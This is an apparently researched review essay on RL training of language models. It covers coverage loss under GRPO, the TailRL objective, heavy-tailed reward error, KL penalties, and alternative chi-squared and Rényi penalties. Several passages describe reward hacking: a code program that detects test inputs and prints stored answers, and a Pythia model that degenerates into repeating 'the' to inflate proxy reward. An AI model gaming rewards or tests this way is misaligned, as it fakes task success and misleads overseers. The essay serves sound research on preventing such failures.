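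The same experiment shows that a net fall can hide gains. Throughout training, Chen and colleagues retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved. Some of these changes must be luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. When they restricted updates to problems on which all eight training samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks, a result that luck explains less naturally.

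They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved in training. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, gating | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
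| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Gating maintains coverage but does not increase it on three of the four benchmarks. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. Still, the gains in first-attempt accuracy are large, so a model can become much more accurate without losing coverage.

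Some of those first-attempt gains may not reflect better reasoning. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its answer boxes contained the right answer, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. They think the gains from short training runs come partly from better instruction following and answer presentation.

The clearest gains in coverage come when a teacher supplies solutions. Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to a small number of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is impressive for so few examples, but because the teacher supplied new solutions, it does not show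 that reinforcement learning discovers them alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raises the whole pass@k curve.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly just raised pass@1. However, a k of 32 may be too small to reveal a loss of rare answers, since base models sometimes overtake trained ones only when k is in the hundreds.

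So standard training often reduces coverage, at least in models of this size, but I don't think the evidence shows that the base model's abilities limit what training can achieve.

### Why rare successes fade

Many of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a small group of answers to each problem, often eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight answers fail, every value is zero and the reward doesn't contribute to the update.

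*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates how often training fails to sample a rare correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 98.4% of the time. If training visits the problem 20 times and the success rate stays the same, there is a 73% chance that the model never samples a correct answer. Yet a user who draws 256 samples from the base model would find one 40% of the time.

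Zhou attributes the loss of rare correct answers to updates elsewhere in training, since a group of failures does not by itself make the correct answer rarer. On this account, those updates change the same network and make its most likely approach to a problem even more likely. On a hard problem that approach is usually wrong, and the rare correct one can become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it often enough. If this is right, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never, and Zhou reports this pattern in a study of 3,000 problems.

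A related obstacle would remain even with more samples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the average reward is poor. The size of the gradient is at most the standard deviation to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the network and the output length.

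A single choice between a right and a wrong option shows why. If the model chooses the right one with probability p, the gradient of p with respect to the network's raw score for that option is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.002 at p = 0.002, about 125 times smaller. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which partly makes up for this when the group contains at least one success. If all eight rewards are identical, there is no signal to rescale.

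Razin and colleagues tested the small models GPT-2 and T5 on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and varied little. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand largely solved the problem. On some datasets, fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

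Researchers have responded to this diagnosis in almost opposite ways. Zhou trains normally on problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model on the rest. Chen and colleagues train mostly on problems where every sample fails, by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. Both methods change training on exactly the problems where GRPO gets no signal, and both papers report better coverage than ordinary GRPO. As far as I know, nobody has compared the two directly.

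A KL penalty applied equally to all problems has a mixed record. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced the variety of summaries instead of restoring it. But in tests on a smaller model, Tang and colleagues saw training collapse without a penalty as numerical differences grew between the sampling and training software. In theory, a stronger penalty keeps a model closer to its reference model, so the first two results are a further sign that real training does not reach the tilted optimum.

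### How a few changed tokens can remove a solution

These effects can occur without widespread change. In the AIME 2024 comparison from *Sparse but Critical*, more than 98% of token positions stayed nearly the same after SimpleRL training, and more than 83% did after DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

The researchers tested whether the few changed positions produce the gains. They let the base model write each answer but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models' distributions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, or under 40 per answer, raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the same level as the trained model. In the reverse experiment, putting base-model tokens into about 5% of positions in the trained model's answers removed the gain.

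At these positions, training mostly moves probability between tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a November study of arithmetic, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning changes the final output distribution rather than the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

Small shifts at a few positions are enough to remove a rare solution. Suppose a proof depends on three unusual choices, each of which the base model makes 20% of the time. The model then finds the proof in 0.8% of attempts, and has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the probability of each choice to 5%, the success rate falls to 0.0125% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls to about 3%. If the answer is a thousand tokens long, changes at three positions would barely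 affect a measure of the shift averaged over all positions.

### Tail-Likelihood RL

A more direct remedy is to change the objective so that rare high scores count for more, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues do with Tail-Likelihood RL (TailRL), released in September 2026. TailRL extends MaxRL, a method for pass-or-fail rewards described in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

MaxRL maximises ln p instead of the success probability p. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a given small increase in p counts 50 times as much on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The logarithm also has a series expansion,

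ln p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. The gradient of ln p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the pass@1 term. *RL2ML* (2026) states the resulting rule for a finite group of sampled answers: each of the K correct answers gets a weight of 1/K, and a group with none gets no update.

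TailRL applies the same idea to graded scores by treating every threshold as its own pass-or-fail test. For scores between 0 and 1, it maximises

∫₀¹ ln P(r > t) dt.

Without the logarithm, this integral is the mean score. The erratic model from earlier scores 0.5 on 98% of its answers, 1 on 1% and 0 on 1%. Improving another 1% of its answers from 0.5 to 1 raises the mean by 0.005, and so does improving the 1% that score 0 to 0.5. With the logarithm, the first change raises TailRL's objective by 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.347, while the second raises it by only 0.5 × ln(1/0.99) = 0.005. TailRL therefore gives much more weight to the upper tail than ordinary training does, but hardly any extra weight to the lower tail.

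Putting the series for the logarithm into the integral gives

gradient of the TailRL objective = Σ (1/k) × gradient of the expected best of k.

With N samples per prompt, the sum stops at k = N. The weight on a threshold that the model clears with probability p is then [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p, which is at most N. For a threshold that one answer in 500 clears, the weight is 500 under the full objective but only about 16 when training with 16 samples. TailRL makes better use of rare successes, but it still can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

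At each threshold, the training rule divides one unit of credit equally among the samples that clear it. A sample's total credit is the sum of its shares over all the thresholds below its score. Suppose four samples score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.

- All four clear the thresholds from 0 to 0.2, so each receives 0.2/4 = 0.05.
- Three clear those from 0.2 to 0.5, and each receives another 0.3/3 = 0.10.
- Two clear those from 0.5 to 0.6, and each receives another 0.1/2 = 0.05.
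- Only the best clears those from 0.6 to 1, and it receives the whole 0.40.

In practice, the method then subtracts the group's average credit, here 0.25. Ordinary reinforcement learning subtracts the average score, here 0.575.

| Score | Total credit | TailRL weight | Ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
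| 1.0 | 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.425 |

Ordinary training slightly reinforces the answer that scores 0.6, while TailRL reinforces only the best one. TailRL also puts 57% of its negative weight on the worst answer, compared with 83% for ordinary training.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that aim to raise the average reward. In one task, a model wrote out routes through a 17 × 17 maze. It got full reward only for a shortest path, but partial reward for ending near the goal. The researchers varied the amount of initial supervised training so that the starting models found a shortest path between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. TailRL improved even the weakest starting models, which GRPO and RLOO did not reliably improve. The differences between the methods were smaller with better starting models.

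In GUI grounding, a model looks at a screenshot and gives the coordinates of the place to click. Models trained with TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL's pass@k kept rising with more samples while RLOO's levelled off early. On the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 samples to match what the RLOO-trained model achieved with 1,024, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 4.

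In the code task, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to make C++ programs faster. A program that failed any test scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed-up, so copying the input unchanged scored 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, so more than 98% of its programs were correct but its average score settled just below 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes, but its average score reached 2.92. Its best program out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

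I find the average score the most informative of these numbers. GRPO and RLOO are designed to raise the average, but TailRL raised it more, so they did not simply give up some exceptional answers for greater reliability. They converged on a safe answer because better ones were too rare in their samples. However, the comparison covers only one small model and gives every method the same amount of training. The main comparisons are also between training methods, so they do not establish that TailRL keeps all of the starting model's rare successes.

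### If the highest scores are wrong

The rewards in these experiments come from direct measurements such as path length, click position and program speed. None of the main experiments tests a reward that is often wrong at the top of its range, so we can only infer from TailRL's formula how it would behave with one.

The formula gives a score of 1 the same value whether or not the answer deserves it. If all of the erratic model's perfect scores were reward errors, doubling their number would still be worth 0.347. Ordinary training would reinforce these answers too, but TailRL gives them more weight relative to common, modest improvements, so a model trained with it should learn to exploit a rare error sooner. In the code task, for instance, a program that recognised the test inputs and printed stored answers could pass every test and run extremely fast. One such program among 16 legitimate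 attempts would receive nearly all of the positive weight.

Scores between 0 and 1 limit how large any one error can be, but the extra weight on an exploit shrinks only as the exploit becomes common. TailRL's advantage thus depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, where a learned reward model may be least reliable. An easy and direct test would be to plant known errors among the highest scores of an otherwise accurate reward, train one model with TailRL and another with GRPO, and compare how quickly each learns to exploit the errors.

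## Heavy-tailed reward error and what a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers get no better. The few reward models that researchers have tested look light-tailed, so ordinary chatbot training probably doesn't fail in this extreme way. Even with light-tailed errors, true utility can suffer if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Bounding the reward, or penalising large increases in probability more heavily, can rule out the extreme failure, but neither makes the reward accurate.

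### A large reward for a small divergence

Kwa and colleagues begin with a result about distributions of numbers (Theorem 1). For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence of less than ε from the original.

The proof builds such a distribution by moving a little probability into the far tail. It picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of values above t from q to p, while values on the same side of t keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is then

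p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the chance of a value above t is 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. This distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Values above 1,000 occur once in a billion draws and average 1,500. Raising their total probability to 1% raises the mean by about 15, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is only 0.01 × ln(10⁷) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats. Weighting a fair coin to land heads 77% of the time produces about the same divergence.

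Higher thresholds give more reward with less divergence if p falls a little more slowly than 1/t. The table uses p = 1/t^0.8, as in one of the paper's illustrations. The last column shows the largest possible increase in the mean at the same divergence if the original distribution were normal with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Rise in mean | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise if normal |
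|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 6.0 | 0.057 | 0.29 |
| 1 million | 1 in 63,000 | 24 | 0.00047 | 0.026 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 16 million | 95 | 0.0000028 | 0.0021 |

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare a value was before fine-tuning. Each unit of probability moved above a reward of t adds roughly t to the mean reward and roughly ln(1/q) nats to the KL divergence, where q is the original probability of exceeding t. With a tail of 1/t³, ln(1/q) is 3 ln t, so a thousandfold increase in t adds only about 21 nats per unit of probability moved. This term grows in proportion to t for an exponential tail, as fast as the reward, and like t²/2 for a normal tail, which is faster.

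### Why light tails limit the reward

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions. If the KL divergence is bounded, the mean is bounded too, and it approaches its original value as the divergence approaches zero.

This follows from the earlier result that the KL-penalised objective can never exceed β ln Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/β). Rearranged, for every β,

average reward ≤ β ln Z + β × KL divergence.

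With light tails, Z is finite once β is large enough, so the right-hand side is a finite limit. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the best choice of β shows that the average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL). With heavy tails, Z is infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no limit.

Mroueh proves a version of the upper bound on the rise in reward for tails between the normal and the exponential, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. Reward can therefore rise faster with exponential-like tails than with normal ones, but the rise still goes to zero as the divergence does.

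### From numbers to language models

Theorem 3 extends the construction from numbers to language models. The construction multiplies the probabilities of all texts that score above t by one factor and those of all other texts by another. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for texts as for scores. A language model with the right next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts, because each text has only one possible sequence of tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

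Corollary 1 extends these results to true utility, V. Suppose V is light-tailed under the reference model but errors make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. Theorem 3 implies that some models have a very large average U and a KL divergence close to zero, and Theorem 2 implies that their average V must be close to the reference model's. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a model like the one in the last row of the table gains 95 in average proxy reward, but its average V can change by at most 0.0024. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, and it can happen even if V and the error X are not independent.

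The small divergence also prevents a large fall in average V, but individual high-scoring answers, though rare, could still be very bad. They would be hard to find by sampling, because the model produces only one in 16 million attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does not limit its average in either direction.

### When light-tailed errors are harmless

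Theorem 4 shows that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the optimal model's average V grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

This is because tilting multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels out when the probabilities are renormalised. V then has the same distribution as if training had used V as the reward.

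Part of the KL divergence still comes from raising the error X, not the true value V. If V and X are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 0.5 raises the average of each by 2 and produces a divergence of 4 nats. With an accurate reward, the same rise in V would produce a divergence of 2 nats.

The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits the assumption that X and V are independent, although the paper's discussion requires it. Without this assumption the theorem is false. If X = −2V, then U = −V, so raising the proxy reward lowers true utility. The theorem also requires that an optimum exist for every small β, which rules out exponential tails as well as heavy ones.

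Conditions weaker than independence can fail in less obvious ways. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise, the error is zero. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V, so the reward model has no bias towards bad answers.

Optimisation nevertheless favours ordinary answers, because only their rewards can be greatly inflated by error. Under tilting with β = 0.5, the average proxy reward is about 8.5 but the average V is 0.49. With β = 0.1, the averages are about 41 and 0.89. An accurate reward would have given an average V of 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

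When answers are selected for a high score in this example from Kwa and colleagues, the limit of V is 1, not 0 as they state, because an answer with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Their point still holds, since V stays near the top of the ordinary range however high the proxy reward goes.

### Whether training would find these models

The theorems prove that bad models exist, but not that training reaches them. When errors are heavy-tailed, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, and training could increase it in many ways. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case true utility could grow too.

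Sampling is also an obstacle, as it is for rare correct answers. A response with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. If it did appear, its score of 1,000 would be easy to spot in the training logs among scores near 1.5.

These obstacles matter less if small errors lead gradually to large ones. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a reward model's score as the true utility and created the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later its answers were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

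Training could add one "the" at a time here, so it did not have to find a one-in-a-billion text by chance. The error was built to be exploitable, and Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on settings such as whether the software clips rewards. The experiment shows that a KL target alone does not prevent the failure, but it does not measure how common the failure is.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that a fixed KL target could lead a model to give up gains in quality. Suppose that the target is 0.5 nats, the model exploits errors in 2% of its answers, the errors have the same 1/t³ tail as before, and V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the errors. If half of the 0.5 nats goes to quality, average V rises by 0.71, and the other half allows errors above 330, which add about 10 to the average reward. If all of it goes to errors, V does not rise, but the errors exceed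 21,000 and add about 640. When errors can be this large, the model can get a much higher proxy reward by giving up the gain in quality.

### Measurements of real reward models

Whether any of this applies to current training depends on how large reward models' errors get. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the Llama 2 7B chat model. Scoring such texts is closer to what happens in training.

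Their tools included the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest values, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls like 1/tᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k, so the 1/t³ tail would give about 0.33. If the estimate keeps drifting as k changes, the data do not support a power-law tail.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores on Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear, because they had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate fluctuated around 0.20. Kwa and colleagues conclude that both reward models are consistent with light tails. They give more weight to the results on Llama's texts because no developer would start from a model that writes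 random tokens.

The Hill estimate may not settle even for some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, because their tails do not follow a power law. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

A bigger problem is that 16,000 samples contain almost no information about much rarer events. Even if no sample has an extreme score, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000, whereas the construction above used events with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using an optimisation method from research on attacks against language models.

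The best sequence they found scored 2.24 on Starling, about 2.6 above the average for Llama's own texts. As mentioned earlier, a model that used this sequence for 1% of its answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by only 0.026. If the scores are normal, tilting could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations at the same divergence. To match that gain when used for 1% of answers, the sequence would have to score more than 500 standard deviations above the average.

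Making this sequence likely would take a large KL divergence because Llama would practically never write it. Its log-probability of −1,340 over 133 tokens is about −10 per token, close to that of picking each token at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. The search maximized reward without considering how plausible the text was, so it may have missed reward errors in text that Llama is more likely to write. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search could change this conclusion.

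So there is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models and little evidence about others. Rewards for agents that act in the world could well behave differently, since quantities such as profits often have heavy tails.

The measurements do not explain why other researchers have seen over-optimisation in experiments with KL penalties, which should prevent it when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

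### Bounding the reward

The most direct remedy is to bound the reward. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the average can rise by at most √(2 × KL), which goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Reward models normally have no such bound because, as Mroueh points out, their last layer can output any number.

A finite maximum reward helps only if it is close to the range of ordinary scores. Any real reward model has a finite maximum, but if that maximum is a million, the limit becomes a million times √(2 × KL), which offers little protection.

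The bound must also apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues describe an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracts a KL penalty. This does not help, because a few enormous rewards can still raise the average enough to bring the bounded function close to its maximum. The best way to improve the objective further is then to reduce the KL divergence towards zero, so near-optimal models have about the same true utility as the reference model.

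In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming rewards. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to measure how often its answers beat the starting model's. With the raw reward, the proxy reward kept rising while this win rate collapsed. Capping the reward at a fixed value reduced the problem, as did raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

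The table shows win rates, adjusted for answer length, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the training data. A rate of 50% means no change from the starting model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid, centred at the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
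| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

The last method uses the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats a reference answer. A lead of 3 gives a reward of 0.953, and a lead of 1,000 gives at most 1, so even an enormous error adds less than 0.05 to the reward of an answer that already leads by 3. Wang and colleagues proposed the transformation in the third row. It has no lower bound, and here it left the model slightly worse than it started.

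It is surprising that clipping fails, since it also bounds the reward. It may fail because the running mean rises as the model learns to exploit the reward model, which raises the bound.

This experiment isn't a clean test of the argument about tails. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training of the critic, an extra network in PPO that predicts future rewards. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Large rewards can evidently damage training in ways unrelated to the theorems.

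Bounding the reward can also cause new errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Suppose its reward is its daily profit, clipped to between −1 and 1. A cautious strategy earns 0.5 every day, and a reckless one earns 1 on 99.9% of days and loses 10,000 on the rest. The reckless strategy's average reward is 0.998, about twice that of the cautious one, but it actually loses about 9 a day on average. A chatbot's reward has the same problem if its lower limit scores fatal advice no lower than a rude reply.

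Another option is to make the reward model cautious about unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made results much better with an ordinary reward model, but results were better without it when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic. A KL penalty is therefore not always necessary, although this result depends on the reward model being pessimistic about the answers that warrant it.

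### Penalising large probability ratios

Developers can instead change the penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the new model's answers, so an answer that becomes ten million times as likely contributes a value of only 16. The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the example where values above 1,000 got a probability of 1%, the KL divergence is 0.151 nats, but χ² is about 100,000. For the three rows of the first table, χ² is about 16,000, 250 million and 4 trillion, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

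If the reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in average reward to σ√χ². This bound also holds for heavy-tailed rewards. For example, the 1/t³ distribution has σ = 0.87, so any model with χ² below 0.01 can raise the average by at most 0.087.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee about true utility. Suppose that proxy reward and true utility have a correlation of r on the reference model's answers. With both gains in standard deviations,

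true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The proxy reward is the sum of a part proportional to true utility and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can rise by at most the square-root term, so any further gain must come from true utility. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the proxy reward can rise by at most 0.5. A rise above 0.3 guarantees that true utility also rises, and a rise of the full 0.5 guarantees that true utility rises by at least 0.25.

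This result is more realistic than Theorem 4 because it does not require independence. But it requires knowing the correlation, and its guarantee covers only modest changes. If the proxy gain stays below the square-root term, the guarantee does not rule out a fall in true utility.

For language models, the χ² penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as true utility and a smaller one as the proxy, and tuned the weight of each penalty. True reward was 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between KL runs. We would expect such a small difference if the reward errors were light-tailed, but one comparison can't establish that they were.

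The choice of penalty mattered more for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the reference policy every time, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Training with penalties on individual actions did not improve on the starting policy. A χ² penalty on how often the agent reached each combination of state and action raised true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on true reward.

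*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also argues for a χ² penalty, but to address a different source of error. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons is least reliable for answers that the reference model rarely gives, and a KL penalty does too little to keep the fine-tuned model away from them. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty with coefficient β allows an answer's probability to grow by up to a factor of about exp(R/β). Adding a χ² term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 10 and β = 1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

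Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers poorly. But the proof assumes a bounded reward, and the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the reward's range, so it does not address heavy tails directly.

### Rényi penalties

The Rényi divergence of order α connects KL and χ²:

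D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1 − α).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher orders put more weight on the largest probability ratios. For the three rows of the first table, the divergence of order 2 is about 9.7, 19 and 29.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out the best model under a limit on this divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough for the model to give only top-scoring answers, the optimum multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to

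(r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) if r > t, and 0 otherwise,

where the limit on the divergence determines the threshold t. This is a truncated power law, in contrast to the exponential multiplier of a KL penalty. Suppose that t = 0 and two answers score 2 and 10. Tilting with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by exp(8), or about 3,000. A Rényi limit of order 2 multiplies them by 5, and one of order 3 by 2.2. As α grows, the optimum approaches a simple cut-off that treats all answers above the threshold alike.

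Truncation also has a drawback, because the optimal model never gives an answer that scores below the threshold. A good answer that the reward model wrongly scores below it would disappear completely, whereas tilting would only make it rarer.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the average reward. They assume that the chance of a score more than x away from the average falls at least as fast as 2 exp(−(x/C)^θ). Here C sets the scale and θ the heaviness of the tail, with 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential ones and less than 1 for heavy ones. The average reward can then rise by at most

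C × (2^(1/θ) × [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends on α and θ. No model can therefore reach an unlimited proxy reward at a fixed Rényi divergence.

The bound is loose, since it allows a rise of more than 2C even for a model that has not changed. It also applies only to the proxy reward and does not guarantee any gain in true utility. Its assumption excludes power laws such as 1/t³, which fall more slowly than any function of this form. For a 1/t³ tail, a Rényi penalty prevents the original failure only if α is large enough. With α below 1.5, some models still have an arbitrarily high reward and a divergence close to zero.

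Best-of-n avoids this failure without any penalty because it can make a response at most n times as likely, and the 1% example requires a factor of ten million. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their assumption about tails, the average reward of best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).

### Experiments with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in GRPO training. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using a small reward model as the proxy. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for true utility. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and regularly tested the model on 128 held-out prompts.

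They did not expect the proxy's own scores to be heavy-tailed, so they raised the absolute value of each score to a power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, scores of 0.5, 2 and 3 become 0.004, 256 and 6,561. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly increases the highest scores. They tried κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10, and penalties of order 1 (KL) to 10, always with β = 1.

With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept climbing. With orders of 2 and above, that score typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of runs, where they added heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead.

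These results fit the theory, but the comparison is biased towards Rényi penalties. For any given model, the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so at the same β a higher-order penalty is at least as strong. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse, as the stronger KL penalty did for Fu and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty separately and found little difference, though their rewards were not artificially heavy-tailed. A fair test would use artificially heavy-tailed rewards and tune each penalty's weight separately.

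GRPO also makes the link to the theorems less direct because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, no answer can get a value above about 2.6, however extreme its score. The power transformation mainly makes the answer with the most extreme score dominate its group.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from weaknesses in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find outputs that a widely used reward model overrates, and tracked quality with a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier, and the separate model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, the tail grew less and the separate score levelled off. The tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, which is a weaker finding than a heavy tail in the strict sense. The result still suggests that light-tailed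 scores on ordinary text do not guarantee light-tailed scores when a model is trained to find the reward model's errors.

### Dependence on the reference model

Every penalty in this section measures change relative to the reference model, so none of them heavily penalises bad behaviour that is already fairly likely under that model. If the reference model gives a harmful action a probability of 5%, a model that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and a χ² divergence of 19, regardless of how heavy the reward's tails are.

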